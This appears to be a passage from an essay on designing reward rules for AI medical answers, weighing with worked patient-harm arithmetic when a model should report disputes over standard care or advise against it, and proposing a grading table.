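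Other parts of the document give reasons for caution. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh how likely, severe, widespread and reversible a harm would be, and to take care with questions about alternative medicine. It also points out that a model talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. But Anthropic also says that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe.

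Anthropic uses the document in training and acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match it. Physicians' labels could work against the document. If raters consistently prefer answers that repeat the guideline, a reward model trained on their choices will penalize the calibrated answer that the written rule requires. A developer can check for this by having the reward model score pairs of answers that give the same recommendation with different degrees of confidence.

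### Reporting a dispute or advising against treatment

An answer can question the consensus without telling anyone to ignore it. Answer C, which described the dispute over the heart drugs, did this using only statements a rater could have checked in 1987.

Suppose a model advised against standard care on all 1,000 questions, every patient followed the advice, and each mistake did equal harm. It would help 80 patients and hurt 920. If it instead recommended standard care but mentioned doubts every time, and those doubts led 5% of patients to give up the treatment, it would help 4 and hurt 46. This does far less harm, but it still hurts more patients than it helps, so a reward shouldn't encourage models to mention doubts that hardly any expert shares.

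The balance improves when the doubts are real and the reader can look into them. Among 100 questions flagged by a panel of three in the earlier table, the consensus is wrong on 31. If doctors who read about the dispute drop 30% of the wrong treatments and 5% of the sound ones, about 9 patients benefit and 3 are harmed. Advising against treatment on all 100 questions would help 31 patients and harm 69.

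A developer could turn this into grading rules:

| What the answer does | How to reward it |
|---|---|
| Recommends standard care and accurately reports weak evidence or real disagreement | Full credit, and more than an answer that leaves the doubts out |
| Recommends standard care but exaggerates a dispute | Deduct for accuracy |
| Advises against standard care because of a later trial in similar patients | Full credit once a second reviewer has confirmed the trial |
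| Advises against standard care by argument alone | Credit for true statements about the evidence, but usually none for the advice. Store the answer and review it when a trial reports. |
| Advises against a practice that good trials support | Mark down |

The "usually" in the fourth row matters for Answer B, because the heart drugs had known dangers and their benefit was only inferred from a measurement. Practices like that are probably wrong more than 8% of the time. If 30% of them were wrong, and giving a harmful drug did three times the damage of withholding a useful one, then treating 100 such patients would cause 90 units of harm and not treating them would cause 70. Answer B would then deserve credit for its advice even without a signal that the consensus was mistaken. The 30% and the threefold ratio are guesses, but a cardiologist could have written them down next to the label in 1987,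 and a reviewer could have corrected them in 1989.
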